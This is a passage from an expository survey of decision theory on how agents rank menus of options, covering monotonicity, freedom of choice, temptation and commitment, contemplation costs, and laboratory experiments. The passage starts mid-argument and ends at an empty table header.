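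Gustafsson concludes instead that freedom of choice has no intrinsic value. He derives a similar contradiction from weaker principles, one of which is monotonicity itself. His options are buying insurance, skipping it and getting it free. Reasonable people may disagree about buying and skipping, but everyone must prefer free insurance to both. The argument, with the menus ranked by the intrinsic value of the freedom they offer, is:

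1. {free} ∼ {buy, skip, free}, because inferior options add nothing and, by monotonicity, do no harm.
2. {buy, skip, free} ≽ {buy, skip}, by monotonicity.
3. {buy, skip} ≻ {buy}, because a reasonable person could prefer either.

It follows that {free} ≻ {buy}, although neither menu offers any choice. Gustafsson finds each principle hard to deny if freedom has intrinsic value, so he rejects the claim that it does.

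Jones and Sugden explained their own contradiction by saying that people confuse two values. A menu can be good because it can satisfy many reasonable preferences, or because it makes the agent choose for herself. Gustafsson replies that the contradiction returns when we combine the two into an overall value. But that follows only if all his principles hold for the combined value, and they might not. {free} is better than {buy} for satisfying reasonable preferences, and {buy, skip} is better than {buy, skip, free} as an occasion for choosing. A combination of the two values could violate either principle. We can therefore still hold that freedom has intrinsic value, but someone who values the act of choosing may have to give up monotonicity to do so.

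### Essential options

Puppe (1996), in *An axiomatic approach to "preference for freedom of choice"*, does not begin with a set of reasonable preferences. He uses the ranking of menus itself to find out which options matter. An option is *essential* in a menu if removing it makes the menu strictly worse. Write E(A) for the set of essential options in A. His axioms are:

- *Preference for freedom of choice*: every menu has at least one essential option. (For single-option menus this holds by convention, since any menu counts as better than none.)
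- *Monotonicity*, in the weak sense used so far.
- *Independence of non-essential options*: A ∼ E(A), so the essential options are together as good as the whole menu.

Say that A *dominates* B if adding B to A brings no improvement, that is, if A ≽ A ∪ B. Puppe's theorem concerns complete and transitive rankings that satisfy the first two axioms. Such a ranking satisfies the third axiom if and only if, for all menus A and B,

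A ≽ A ∪ B exactly when E(A ∪ B) ⊆ A.

A dominates B exactly when A contains every essential option of A ∪ B. If A contains them all, it is at least as good as E(A ∪ B) by monotonicity, and E(A ∪ B) ties with A ∪ B by the third axiom, so A dominates B. If A lacks some essential option x, removing x from A ∪ B leaves a strictly worse menu that still contains A. By monotonicity A is no better than that menu, so A is strictly worse than A ∪ B and does not dominate B. Conversely, if this rule holds for all menus, applying it to E(A) and A gives the third axiom.

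For the diner with uncertain tastes, the essential options in {steak, chicken, fish} were steak and chicken. So {steak, chicken} dominates {fish}. Neither {steak, fish} nor {chicken, fish} dominates the other, because each lacks an essential option, and the theorem does not determine which is better.

Barberà and colleagues say that the class of rankings satisfying all three axioms is "very large", for two reasons. The axioms barely restrict which options are essential, and the theorem doesn't restrict how to rank two menus when neither dominates the other. The axioms do imply that deleting an inessential option leaves the set of essential options unchanged, but this is a weak constraint.

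The class includes the cardinality ranking, in which every option is essential. It also includes the indirect-utility ranking of an agent who has one known taste and is never indifferent between options, in which only the best option on each menu is essential. So an agent that cares only about its final option can satisfy the axiom called preference for freedom of choice. *Essential alternatives and set-dependent preferences* generalises Puppe's approach and explains why axioms of this kind cannot single out one ranking.

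Puppe and Xu tried to settle more comparisons by counting essential options. To compare A with B, they find the essential options in A ∪ B and prefer the menu that contains more of them. Hopping is then not counted when the other menu includes walking, which deals with Sen's example.

The rule can rank menus in a circle. Suppose a kitchen can serve one excellent steak, three poorer steaks with different faults, chicken and fish, and that the poorer steaks are inessential whenever the excellent one is present, while every option is essential otherwise. The three poorer steaks beat {chicken, fish} by three essential options to two, and {chicken, fish} beats the excellent steak by two to one. But the excellent steak beats the three poorer ones by one to zero, because its presence makes them inessential.

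### Combining the best option with the number of options

An agent may care about both what it ends up with and how much choice it has. In *Ranking Opportunity Sets* (1994), Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu studied rankings that combine the two. Two of these are *lexicographic* rules, meaning that one consideration decides and the other only breaks ties. The agent can compare each menu's best option first and count options only if the best ones tie, or count first and compare best options only if the counts are equal. If the diner prefers steak to chicken and chicken to fish, the two rules rank her seven menus as follows.

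| Place | Best option first | Number of options first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | {steak, chicken, fish} | {steak, chicken, fish} |
| 2 | {steak, chicken} ∼ {steak, fish} | {steak, chicken} ∼ {steak, fish} |
| 3 | {steak} | {chicken, fish} |
| 4 | {chicken, fish} | {steak} |
| 5 | {chicken} | {chicken} |
| 6 | {fish} | {fish} |

With three options, the rules give different rankings only for {steak} and {chicken, fish}. Bossert and colleagues give an axiom to support each ranking. Under the *indirect preference principle*, a menu's best option on its own is better than a menu of all its other options. Under *simple priority of freedom*, any two options are better than one, even if the one is preferred to both. They also describe a more cautious ranking that puts one menu above another only if it is better on at least one criterion and worse on neither, so {steak} and {chicken, fish} are left unranked.

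Both lexicographic rules put {walk} above {hop}, as Sen wanted. But both are strictly monotonic, so they also put {walk, hop} above {walk}. Romero-Medina's *More on preference and freedom* avoids this by counting only the options that a reasonable person could choose from the set of all options, so hopping never counts. But fish would not count either if reasonable people always preferred steak or chicken, even on a menu where fish is the only alternative to steak.

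Lexicographic rules are extreme in another way. A diner who looks at the best option first would not give up steak for any number of other dishes, while one who counts options first would give it up for any two. Barberà and colleagues describe a compromise by Bhaskar Dutta and Arunava Sen. A menu gets λ₁ points for every option, on the menu or not, that is no better than the menu's best option, plus λ₂ points for each option on the menu. Suppose there are four dishes, with steak the favorite and soup the least preferred, and that λ₁ = 1.5 and λ₂ = 1. Then {steak} scores 4 × 1.5 + 1 = 7, {chicken, fish} scores 3 × 1.5 + 2 = 6.5, and {chicken, fish, soup} scores 3 × 1.5 + 3 = 7.5. A diner with these weights would give up steak for a choice of the three other dishes, but not for a choice of two.

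## When a smaller menu is better

Under the rules that combine the best meal with the number of dishes, a diner may give up steak for a wider choice, but she never pays to have a dish removed from the menu. Yet people do limit their own options. Someone quitting smoking keeps no cigarettes in the house, and a saver puts money into an account she cannot touch until she retires.

Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, say that an agent has a *preference for commitment* if it strictly prefers some menu to a larger menu that contains it. If the agent's ranking of menus is complete, this is equivalent to violating monotonicity, so one reasonable agent with a preference for commitment shows that monotonicity does not hold for everyone. A reasonable agent might have this preference for at least four reasons: its tastes may change, an option may tempt it, a long menu may take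 effort to think through, or others may react to what it is able to do.

### Tastes that change before the choice

A saver is choosing an account in January. Spending the money in June will give her 10 units of utility, and spending it in December will give her 15. In January she gives the two months equal weight, so she wants to wait. But she knows that in June she will count anything later at half its value. Waiting will then seem worth only 7.5, so she will spend the money. An ordinary account lets her spend in either month, but because she will spend in June, it is worth only 10 to her in January. An account locked until December is worth 15, so she strictly prefers it even though it gives her fewer options.

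Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, began economists' work on agents like this. On his approach, the agent chooses the best plan among those that she will actually follow. Write u for the utility she uses now and v for the utility that will govern her later choice. Then the value of a menu is

V(A) = max { u(x) : x is in A, and v(x) ≥ v(y) for every y in A }.

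She finds the options that are best by v, and values the menu by whichever of those is best by u. If u and v always agree, this is the indirect-utility ranking, and monotonicity holds. Monotonicity can fail if they disagree about even one pair of options.

The saver knows exactly what she will want in June and would rather not get it, whereas the diner was unsure whether she would want steak or chicken but was happy to get whichever she turned out to want.

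Monotonicity is a condition on how the agent ranks menus now, and in January the saver has only her January taste to rank them by. By her June taste the locked account is worse, at 7.5 against 10, and it is fair to ask why January's taste should count for more. Gul and Pesendorfer point out that Strotz's model allows a clear judgement about the agent's welfare only when all of her "selves" gain, and removing an option never makes them all gain. This objection bears on whether the locked account is good for her over her whole life, which is a separate question from whether her January ranking is reasonable.

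How much weight the earlier taste deserves also depends on the kind of change. According to Shefrin (2025), economists who speak of changing utility functions typically mean that people appear to change their minds, for instance by repeatedly putting something off until tomorrow. A procrastinator keeps returning to her earlier view, since every day she wants the job done by the next day, and this gives the earlier view some authority. A student who despises money at twenty and signs a contract that will keep her from ever earning much also prefers a smaller menu, but her reasons for trusting the earlier taste are much weaker.

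### Temptation

In Gul and Pesendorfer's main example nobody's preferences change between the two periods. A person prefers a vegetarian lunch to a hamburger in the morning, when she isn't hungry, and knows that she will crave the hamburger at lunchtime. Call the two meals salad and burger. She can go to a restaurant that serves no burgers. If there isn't one, she can resist the craving and eat the salad anyway, but resisting is unpleasant. Her ranking is then

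{salad} ≻ {salad, burger} ≻ {burger}.

She ranks the pair below {salad} because the burger will bother her, and above {burger} because she expects to eat the salad. Strotz's agent never has this ranking, because an option she won't take doesn't bother her. For her, the pair always ties with whichever meal she will end up eating, offered alone.

Gul and Pesendorfer allow for both kinds of agent with an axiom called *set betweenness*:

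If A ≽ B, then A ≽ A ∪ B ≽ B.

A menu that combines two others is no better than the better one and no worse than the worse one. This axiom follows from three assumptions about temptation: an option the agent does not choose can never make her better off, options can be ranked by how tempting they are, and only the most tempting option on the menu matters.

1. Take whichever of A and B contains x. It is at least as good as A ∪ B, because she can choose x from it and face no more temptation.
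2. Take whichever of A and B contains y. It is no better than A ∪ B, because anything she would choose from it she could also choose from A ∪ B, and y is tempting her either way.

So A ∪ B ranks between the two menus, at least as good as one and no better than the other.

Set betweenness and monotonicity are compatible only for an agent who has one known taste and cares only about the best option on a menu. If A ≽ B, set betweenness gives A ≽ A ∪ B and monotonicity gives A ∪ B ≽ A, so A ∼ A ∪ B, which is Kreps's condition 1.2 for such an agent. A diner who strictly wants flexibility violates set betweenness, and one who strictly wants commitment violates monotonicity. Someone who wants flexibility about some things and commitment about others fits neither theory.

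Their main theorem concerns menus of lotteries over meals. Suppose a ranking of these menus is complete, transitive and continuous, and satisfies an independence condition like the one in expected utility theory. It also satisfies set betweenness if and only if there are two utility functions u and v such that

V(A) = max { u(x) + v(x) : x in A } − max { v(y) : y in A }

represents it. Here u is the agent's ranking of options when nothing else is on the menu, and v measures how tempting each option is. At lunchtime she chooses the x with the highest u(x) + v(x), a compromise between what she approves of and what she craves. Her cost of self-control is the gap between the v of the most tempting option and the v of the one she takes. (Later work treats the term after the minus sign as a taste state with a negative weight.)

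Let salad have u = 3 and v = 0, and let burger have u = 1 and v = 1.5. The upper half of the table shows the values of the three menus, and the lower half shows their values with burger's v raised to 3.

| Burger's v | Menu | Highest u + v | Highest v | Value | She eats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | {salad} | 3 | 0 | 3 | salad |
| 1.5 | {salad, burger} | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | salad |
| 1.5 | {burger} | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1 | burger |
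| 3 | {salad} | 3 | 0 | 3 | salad |
| 3 | {salad, burger} | 4 | 3 | 1 | burger |
| 3 | {burger} | 4 | 3 | 1 | burger |

When the burger's v is 1.5, she eats the salad whether or not the burger is there, but resisting the burger takes away half the value of her lunch. When v is 3, resisting would leave her with 3 − 3 = 0, so she gives in and gets 1. She switches at v = 2. Below that point, the burger's presence lowers the value of her lunch by v, and above it the loss stays at 2, the difference in value between the two meals, however strong the craving gets. If we multiply v by a larger and larger constant, she eventually gives in, and the ranking approaches Strotz's.

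This gives a better answer than Strotz's model to the question of whose taste should count, because there is only one person, with one ranking of menus, and she is plainly better off without the burger.

But she sometimes prefers a larger menu. Suppose a café that serves salad and burgers, where the burger has v = 1.5, adds a chicken wrap with u = 2 and v = 2. The highest u + v is now 4 and the highest v is 2, so the menu's value rises from 1.5 to 2. She eats the wrap, which she likes less than salad but doesn't have to resist.

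The assumption that only the most tempting option matters is open to doubt. Suppose crisps and chocolate both have u = 0 and v = 1. The formula then assigns a value of 2 to {salad, crisps}, {salad, chocolate} and the menu with all three. But someone who finds it harder to resist two snacks than one would rank the menu with all three lowest, which violates set betweenness. Gul and Pesendorfer say they exclude this kind of cumulative temptation, as well as temptation that strikes at random, to stay close to the standard model. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2009), in *Temptation-Driven Preferences*, argue that set betweenness is too restrictive for a theory of temptation. This objection doesn't support monotonicity, since the person with two snacks to resist has even more reason to want a smaller menu.

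### The cost of thinking about more options

An agent with stable tastes and no cravings may still dislike long menus because choosing from them takes effort. Suppose a diner has to think about a dish to learn how good it would be. Each dish's value to her is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, independently of the others, and the effort of thinking about one dish subtracts 0.02. If she thinks about all n dishes and orders the best, the menu is worth n/(n + 1) − 0.02n to her on average. That is 0.69 for three dishes, 0.74 for six and 0.55 for twenty. Each dish beyond the sixth makes the menu worse for her, because the more dishes she has already considered, the less likely another is to improve on the best of them, while considering it takes the same effort.

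She could think about six dishes and stop. Twenty dishes would then be worth as much to her as six, and her ranking would be monotonic. Ergin showed this for a general model in which thinking takes effort. The case against monotonicity therefore works only if the agent can't easily stop.

A diner with an allergy may have to read the whole menu to find out what she can eat, or she may not know which dishes to skip. If a chef who knows her has picked out six dishes that will suit her, a menu with only those six is better for her than one that lists them, unmarked, among fourteen others. A smaller menu may also be better if she can settle on a dish but then spends the meal wondering about the ones she passed over.

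Longer menus may also change what people choose. *How choice proliferation affects revealed preferences* (Le Lec, Lumeau and Tarroux, 2021) reports an experiment in which subjects preferred familiar options to unfamiliar ones more often when the choice set was large. The experimenters had expected this because they thought larger sets make decisions harder, which makes familiar, easily judged options relatively more attractive. Suppose a diner would order an excellent curry from a list of six dishes but her usual steak from a list of twenty. With the longer list she misses the curry, even though she orders none of the added dishes. The experiment does not show whether people foresee this effect and would rank the smaller menu higher.

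### When other people react to the menu

Suppose the owner of the only steakhouse in a small town hears that a chain may open across the street. If it does, she can share the market or start a price war. The profits are as follows.

| What happens | Owner's profit | Chain's profit |
|---|---|---|
| The chain stays away | 4 | 0 |
| The chain opens and the owner shares the market | 2 | 2 |
| The chain opens and the owner starts a price war | 1 | −1 |

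If the owner is free to share or fight, she will share, because sharing earns her 2 and fighting earns her 1. The chain can work this out, so it opens, and she makes 2. Now suppose that before the chain decides, she signs a contract with her customers that forces her to slash her prices if a rival appears. The contract reduces her menu from {share, fight} to {fight}. The chain would now lose 1 by opening, so it stays away and she makes 4.

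The owner has one settled aim, no cravings and no trouble thinking. She gains by giving up the response she would have chosen, and she never has to use the one she keeps, provided the chain knows about the contract. If the chain has not heard of it, the chain opens, she has to fight, and she makes 1. If q is the probability that the chain hears in time, signing is worth 4q + (1 − q) = 1 + 3q to her, which is better than keeping both responses only if q is greater than one third. Signing is also useless if she can cancel the contract later, because the chain would expect her to.

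Monotonicity compares two menus with everything else held equal, and the chain's decision is not equal here, so the example does not refute the condition. But this also limits how far the condition can guide an agent who has rivals or partners. The owner cannot choose between {fight} and {share, fight} with the chain's behaviour held fixed, because that behaviour depends on which menu she chooses.

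### Replies in defence of monotonicity

Monotonicity rests on the idea that an agent can ignore any option she does not want, but this answers only some of these cases. It takes care of the diner who can stop reading after six dishes. It does not help the steakhouse owner, because she needs the chain to ignore her freedom to share. The saver won't want to ignore the money in June. And for the person at lunch, ignoring the burger is what lowers her utility by 1.5. Someone who could ignore the burger without effort would be as well off at the café as at a salad bar, and would have no use for commitment.

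This reply keeps all of monotonicity's empirical content, because it implies that nobody will ever pay to have an option removed. But some people do. A defender may then say that the condition is meant for ideally rational agents, who have no cravings. This restriction excludes the burger case, but it also means that the condition can't help people who do have cravings decide which restaurant to book. It doesn't exclude the steakhouse case, because the owner's reasoning is faultless.

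A subtler reply is that the lunch example describes the options too coarsely. Eating salad while longing for a burger is a different and worse outcome than eating salad in peace. The salad bar offers only salad eaten in peace. The café offers salad eaten with longing, and a burger eaten when salad was available. Under this description, the café's menu does not contain the salad bar's menu, so monotonicity does not rank the two menus, and the person at lunch does not violate it.

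This seems correct as an account of her experience. It resembles the suggestion that a donor's satisfaction at having given freely is part of the outcome. Gul and Pesendorfer do something similar when they extend the agent's preferences to pairs made up of a menu and the option she chooses from it. They credit Mark Machina with observing that an inconsistency over time can disappear if we define preferences over a large enough set of objects.

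But under the redescription, monotonicity holds whatever the diner prefers, because no menu contains another. With steak, chicken and fish there were seven menus, and in 12 of the 21 pairs of menus one contained the other. Labeling each meal with the menu it comes from turns the three meals into 12 different outcomes, and no two menus share any of them. Some comparisons between these new outcomes are also impossible to observe. If a diner strictly prefers to order steak from the three-dish menu, no experiment can show how she ranks ordering chicken from that menu against ordering fish from it, since she will do neither.

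The finer description can yield predictions if we add assumptions about which differences between menus matter. Gul and Pesendorfer assume, for instance, that if the final choice stays the same, a smaller menu is at least as good as a larger one, which is the reverse of monotonicity. Together with two more assumptions about what tempts what, and a continuity condition, this implies set betweenness. The predictions then come from this theory of temptation.

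The last reply is that the power to commit is itself an option. In the morning the person can go to the salad bar or to the café. She is better off than someone who can only go to the café, so her apparent wish for fewer options is a wish for more options one stage earlier. Economists have also built three-period models with an axiom that the agent likes having the option to commit.

Monotonicity does have content at this earlier stage, since it implies that nobody will pay to avoid an offer of commitment. But the person still ranks {salad} above {salad, burger}, so the defender has given up monotonicity for menus of meals to keep it for sets of menus. The same problem can also arise for sets of menus. If she chooses where to eat at noon, when she is already hungry and can smell the café, she might prefer in the morning that only the salad bar be open. The defender can appeal to a still earlier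 decision, before any temptation starts, but each step back leaves fewer observable decisions.

### What people choose in experiments

Toussaert (2018), in *Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices*, tested these ideas with 120 subjects in a laboratory at New York University. Each subject first wrote down an incredible or strange event from their own life, and an assistant picked the most entertaining story. The subjects then had to watch a four-digit number that changed every second for 45 minutes and enter the latest number at each of five prompts, earning $2 per correct answer. They could read the winning story during the task, but those who did gave up payment for one prompt.

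Before the task, subjects ranked three menus: one that withheld the story, one that showed it to them, and one that let them choose. Toussaert gave every subject a 50 per cent chance of getting the menu with the choice, however they had ranked it. Otherwise, a lottery picked the menu, with better odds for those the subject had ranked higher. Subjects therefore had a reason to rank the menus honestly, and Toussaert could also see what people did with a choice they had wanted to avoid.

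Subjects could rank one menu above another without giving anything up, so some of them may have done so when they hardly cared about the difference. Toussaert therefore also asked how much they would pay, up to 50 cents, or how many extra minutes they would work on the task, up to ten, to replace a lower-ranked menu with a higher one. The last column of the table treats two menus as tied if the subject would not pay or work longer to get the higher-ranked one.

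| Ranking of the menus | Subjects, by first ranking | Subjects, by willingness to pay |
|---|---|---|
| No story ≻ choice ≻ story | 43 (36%) | 28 (23%) |
| No story ≻ story ≻ choice | 8 (7%) | 10 (8%) |
| No story ≻ choice ∼ story | 3 (3%) | 3 (3%) |
| Story ≻ choice ≻ no story | 5 (4%) | 5 (4%) |
| Choice strictly above both others | 41 (34%) | at least 20 (17%) |
| No story ∼ choice ≻ story | 11 (9%) | 36 (30%) |
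| All three tied | among "other" | 11 (9%) |
| Other | 9 (8%) | 7 (6%) |

Subjects in the first four rows strictly prefer a single-option menu to a larger menu that contains it, which violates monotonicity. They make up 49 per cent of the sample by the first ranking and 38 per cent by willingness to pay, while the share that strictly wanted the choice falls from 34 per cent to about half that. Most of the other subjects were indifferent about keeping an option they did not want, or about everything.

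The subjects in the top row have the ranking that Gul and Pesendorfer describe. Only three subjects had the ranking of a Strotz agent who expects to read the story and wishes she wouldn't. Of the 43 subjects whose first ranking put them in the top row, only one guessed that someone with the same ranking would read the story. When 27 of these 43 were given the choice anyway, one read it, compared with a quarter of the other subjects. So they wanted to remove an option that they correctly expected to turn down.

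Price explains only part of the result. Of those 43 subjects, 25 would pay to have the choice removed, and the average for the whole group was 14 cents. Toussaert contrasts this with an experiment by Augenblick and colleagues (2015), in which 59 per cent of subjects chose commitment when it was free and almost none did when it cost 25 cents. Since reading the story could cost a subject $2, subjects might also have been paying to insure against giving in. On average, the amounts were close to what subjects could expect to lose, but those who could expect to lose more did not pay more. The sample is too small to rule out a connection between expected loss and payment.

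Effort is a more serious rival explanation. A subject who was certain not to read the story, but was bothered by having to keep deciding not to, would rank the menus the same way as someone who was tempted. Two findings favour temptation. Subjects in this group who were interested in the story would pay 20 cents on average to lose access to it, while those who weren't would pay 7. People with the choice also did worse at the task, with 32 per cent answering all five prompts correctly, compared with 52 per cent of those without access. This gap shrinks only slightly when Toussaert controls for differences in how subjects had ranked the menus, but it becomes only marginally significant. By three of four measures, the drop in performance was concentrated among subjects for whom reading the story went against their earlier plans.

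Commitment was much less popular in an online experiment where nothing was especially tempting. In *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, Dean and McNeill (2014) hired 239 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to add pairs of three-digit numbers. A "Low" contract paid 20 cents for 20 correct sums, a "High" contract paid 40 cents for 50, and a "Flex" contract let the worker do either. Workers tried all three, then repeatedly chose between contracts, with a small payment added to one or the other. They counted as strictly preferring a contract only if they would give up at least a cent to have it.

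Dean and McNeill discarded workers who had made plainly careless choices, such as turning down a payment larger than any contract could earn them. Of the 124 who remained:

- 35 per cent strictly preferred Flex to both of the other contracts;
- 32 per cent ranked the contracts by their best option alone;
- 19 per cent were indifferent among all three;
- 6 per cent strictly preferred a smaller contract to Flex;
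- 9 per cent had preferences that went round in a circle.

Among all 239 workers, including the careless ones, 43 per cent preferred flexibility. That share is higher than the one without the careless workers, so leaving them out did not exaggerate the preference. These workers gave up money to get the larger menu, so price cannot explain their choice. Dean and McNeill think they were unsure how much effort the money would seem worth when the time came. In support of this, workers who had paid to include a target were more likely to use it. In a further treatment with 149 workers, the number of sums needed for the higher payment was sometimes set at random after they chose a contract, and more of them wanted flexibility.

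The two experiments do not really conflict. Toussaert designed a setting to tempt people and made explicit what they would lose by giving in, whereas few people are tempted by 30 more sums. The difference between 38 and 6 per cent is mostly a difference between situations, and neither figure estimates how many people in general prefer smaller menus. The same person can also prefer a smaller menu in one case and a larger one in another. In *Attitudes toward choice with incomplete preferences*, Arlegi, Bourgeois-Gironde and Hualde found that a subject's attitude to choice varies from one choice set to another, depending on how the subject ranks the options in it.

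Other evidence suggests that people can dislike choosing as such. In *On Attitudes to Choice*, Le Lec and Tarroux (2020) asked subjects to value menus of different sizes and contents, and found that a menu was worth significantly less to them than its preferred element alone. In an earlier working paper, *On attitude towards choice*, they had measured value by the least money a subject would accept in place of the menu. A result like this contradicts monotonicity directly, but random errors in the stated values can produce the same pattern. Suppose two items are both worth $10 to a subject, who overstates or understates each by $1 at random. If the experimenter assumes that the item with the higher stated value is the preferred one, its stated value will be $10.50 on average, and a menu correctly valued at $10 will seem to be worth less than the preferred item. An independent measure of which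 item the subject prefers avoids this problem. Even then, a low value for the menu doesn't show whether the subject minds the effort of choosing, expects to regret the choice, or fears making it badly.

These experiments all measure what people want beforehand, but people can misjudge what they will do. Le Yaouanq analyses when a preference for smaller menus can come from expected decision costs, and reports an experiment in which many subjects were at least partly naive about their own later choices. Naive people overlook commitments that would benefit them, so few people may buy commitment even if many need it. In Toussaert's experiment, 16 of the subjects who could choose whether to read the story read it, and nearly half of those 16 had expected not to.

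## What monotonicity leaves open

Many subjects in these experiments did rank larger menus at least as high as the smaller menus inside them. Even if we knew that someone always did this, we couldn't predict most of her choices between menus, because monotonicity applies only to nested menus and most pairs are not nested. We also wouldn't know why she wants more options.

### The comparisons it decides

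A menu either includes or leaves out each of n options, so there are 2ⁿ combinations and 2ⁿ − 1 nonempty menus. These form (2ⁿ − 1)(2ⁿ − 2)/2 = (2ⁿ − 1)(2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1) pairs of distinct menus.

To count the nested pairs, call the larger menu A and the smaller one B. Each option is in both menus, in A only, or in neither, so there are 3ⁿ ways to fill the two menus. Some of these are not pairs of distinct menus:

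- In 2ⁿ of them, no option is in both, so B is empty.
- In another 2ⁿ − 1, no option is in A only, so A and B are the same menu.

Subtracting these leaves 3ⁿ − 2ⁿ⁺¹ + 1 nested pairs.

| Options | Menus | Pairs of menus | Nested pairs | Share nested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 66.7% |
| 3 | 7 | 21 | 12 | 57.1% |
| 4 | 15 | 105 | 50 | 47.6% |
| 5 | 31 | 465 | 180 | 38.7% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 522,753 | 57,002 | 10.9% |
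| 20 | 1,048,575 | 549,754,241,025 | 3,484,687,250 | 0.63% |

When the number of options, n, is large, monotonicity ranks a share of about 2 × (3/4)ⁿ of all pairs of menus, so each new option cuts the share by roughly a quarter. If we drew two menus at random from 20 dishes, monotonicity would rank them about once in 158 draws.

People rarely choose between menus drawn at random, though. The basic and full versions of a program are nested menus, and so are a restaurant's menus with and without a new dish. In cases like these, monotonicity is more useful than the table suggests. But two rival restaurants usually each serve something the other doesn't, and then monotonicity doesn't rank their menus.

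For the diner with three dishes, the nine pairs that monotonicity leaves open are:

- one dish against another: {steak} and {chicken}, {steak} and {fish}, {chicken} and {fish};
- one dish against the other two: {steak} and {chicken, fish}, {chicken} and {steak, fish}, {fish} and {steak, chicken};
- two dishes against a different two: {steak, chicken} and {steak, fish}, {steak, chicken} and {chicken, fish}, {steak, fish} and {chicken, fish}.

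She can rank any one of these pairs either way, and the same is true of any single pair of non-nested menus. Suppose A and B are non-nested menus drawn from n options, and let x be an option in A but not in B. Give x a weight of n and every other option a weight of 1, and rank menus by total weight. A scores at least n, while B scores at most n − 1 because it lacks x, so A ≻ B. The ranking is strictly monotonic because adding an option always raises the total. To get B ≻ A instead, we give the large weight to an option that is in B but not in A.

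She can't always settle several open pairs independently, however. Suppose she ranks {steak} above {chicken, fish} and {chicken} above {steak, fish}. Monotonicity then gives

{steak} ≻ {chicken, fish} ≽ {chicken} ≻ {steak, fish} ≽ {steak},

so {steak} would be better than itself. At most one dish can be strictly better on its own than the other two together.

### The rankings it excludes

By another measure, monotonicity is very demanding. There are 7! = 5,040 ways to put the seven menus in order without ties, and only 48 of them are monotonic. (Without ties, a monotonic ranking is also strictly monotonic.)

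To count the 48, start from the top. The full menu must come first. Next must come two of the two-dish menus, because no single dish can appear until both of the two-dish menus containing it have appeared. The order in which the three two-dish menus appear can be any of six. There are then two cases:

1. The last two-dish menu comes next, followed by the three single dishes in any of six orders. This gives 6 × 6 = 36 rankings.
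2. The dish that the first two two-dish menus share comes next, then the last two-dish menu, then the other two dishes in either order. This gives 6 × 2 = 12 rankings.

So monotonicity excludes 99 per cent of the rankings but leaves 43 per cent of the comparisons open. It excludes so many rankings because a single mistake in the 12 nested comparisons rules a ranking out. One ranking in 105 passes. The share would be one in 4,096 if the 12 comparisons were independent coin tosses, but some of them follow from others. For example, if the full menu is above {steak, chicken} and {steak, chicken} is above {steak}, then the full menu is above {steak} by transitivity. For each of the nine open pairs, some of the 48 rankings that pass put one menu higher and the rest put the other higher.

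The result is similar if we allow ties. There are then 47,293 complete and transitive rankings of the seven menus, of which 892 are monotonic. Only 13 of those 892 rank menus by their best option alone, as a diner with one known taste would. There is one such ranking for each way of ranking the three dishes with ties allowed.

The contrast grows with the number of dishes. With four, about one in 778,000 rankings without ties is monotonic, but monotonicity still allows 1,680,384 of them and leaves 55 pairs open. Nishimura and Ok (2023) point out in *Best Complete Approximations of Preference Relations* that no formula is known for the number of complete rankings that extend an arbitrary incomplete one. Even counting only those without ties is computationally hard in general.

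We also shouldn't treat the remaining rankings as equally probable. Only four of the 48 put {steak} above {chicken, fish}, but the share of diners who would give up chicken and fish for steak could still be large. It depends on how many people love steak, which we can't learn by counting rankings.

### One ranking, several motives

We can infer little about an agent's reasons from a monotonic ranking. One theorem shows that extreme pessimism about future tastes can explain every such ranking, and another shows that the effort of working out what one wants can also explain every one.

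The theorem about pessimism comes from Gorno and Natenzon (2018), in *Subjective ambiguity and preference for flexibility*. Their agent doesn't know which taste state will occur and values each menu as if the worst one for that menu will. The value of menu A is

V(A) = minₛ max { U(z, s) : z in A }.

To use the formula, we find the utility of the best option on the menu in each state, and then take the lowest of these utilities. Adding an option can't lower the best utility in any state, so it can't lower the minimum, and every ranking of this form is monotonic. Gorno and Natenzon prove a strong form of the converse, that every utility function representing a monotonic ranking can be written using this formula without rescaling.

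When the number of options is finite, a short construction shows this. Start with any numbers V(A) that represent a monotonic ranking, and let X be the menu with every option on it. Invent one taste state for each menu B. In state B, each option that is in B has utility V(B), and each option outside B has utility V(X). Now work out the value of a menu A:

1. If A contains an option outside B, then the best utility available in state B is V(X), which is at least V(A) by monotonicity.
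2. If A lies inside B, then every option in A has utility V(B) in state B, which is also at least V(A) by monotonicity.
3. In state A, every option in A has utility V(A).

So the lowest of these utilities is exactly V(A).

Suppose a diner values the full menu of steak, chicken and fish at 3 and each of the six smaller menus at 0. This ranking is odd but monotonic. Adding chicken to {steak} leaves the value at 0, but adding it to {steak, fish} raises the value to 3. Kreps's formula, which averages over taste states, can't produce this ranking, because under it a dish that adds nothing to steak alone also adds nothing to steak and fish together.

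For this diner, the construction needs only the states that correspond to the three two-dish menus. In the state for {steak, chicken}, those two dishes are worth 0 and fish is worth 3, so she craves only fish. In the other two states, she craves only chicken or only steak. A two-dish menu is worth 0 in the worst case, when she craves the missing dish. Only the full menu includes the dish she craves in every state.

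We built her states from her ranking, so they can't be independent evidence that she is a pessimist. The same construction works for a cheerful diner who always orders steak and values menus by their best dish, and for one who ranks menus by the number of dishes.

The theorem about effort is due to Haluk Ergin (2003). As Ergin and Sarver (2005), in *A Unique Costly Contemplation Representation*, state it, a ranking of menus of finitely many options is monotonic if and only if it fits an agent who can think about her tastes before choosing, at a cost, and who thinks exactly as much as is worthwhile. (They take the ranking to be complete and transitive.)

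In Ergin's model there is a finite set of equally likely taste states. A way of thinking is a partition P, which divides the states into groups. If the agent thinks in this way, she pays c(P) and learns which group contains the true state, but not which state in the group it is. She then picks the best option for that group as a whole. The value of a menu is

V(A) = max over P of [ W(A, P) − c(P) ],

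where W(A, P) is the sum, over the groups in P, of the highest total utility that a single option in A gives across the states in the group. A longer menu is never worse for this agent because she can ignore the added options, as Ergin and Sarver (2010) note in the published version of *A Unique Costly Contemplation Representation*.

This account also fits the diner who cares only about the full menu. Suppose she is equally likely to crave each of the three dishes. The dish she craves will be worth 3 to her and the others nothing, and the effort of working out which one she craves is equivalent to losing 1.5. Without thinking, she orders any dish and gets 1 on average. If the menu has two dishes, thinking raises the average to 2, but the extra 1 is less than the 1.5 she loses in effort, so she doesn't bother. If it has all three, thinking raises the average to 3, which leaves 1.5 after subtracting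 the effort.

| Menu | Worst case | Average, if she knows her craving | Average, if working it out costs 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
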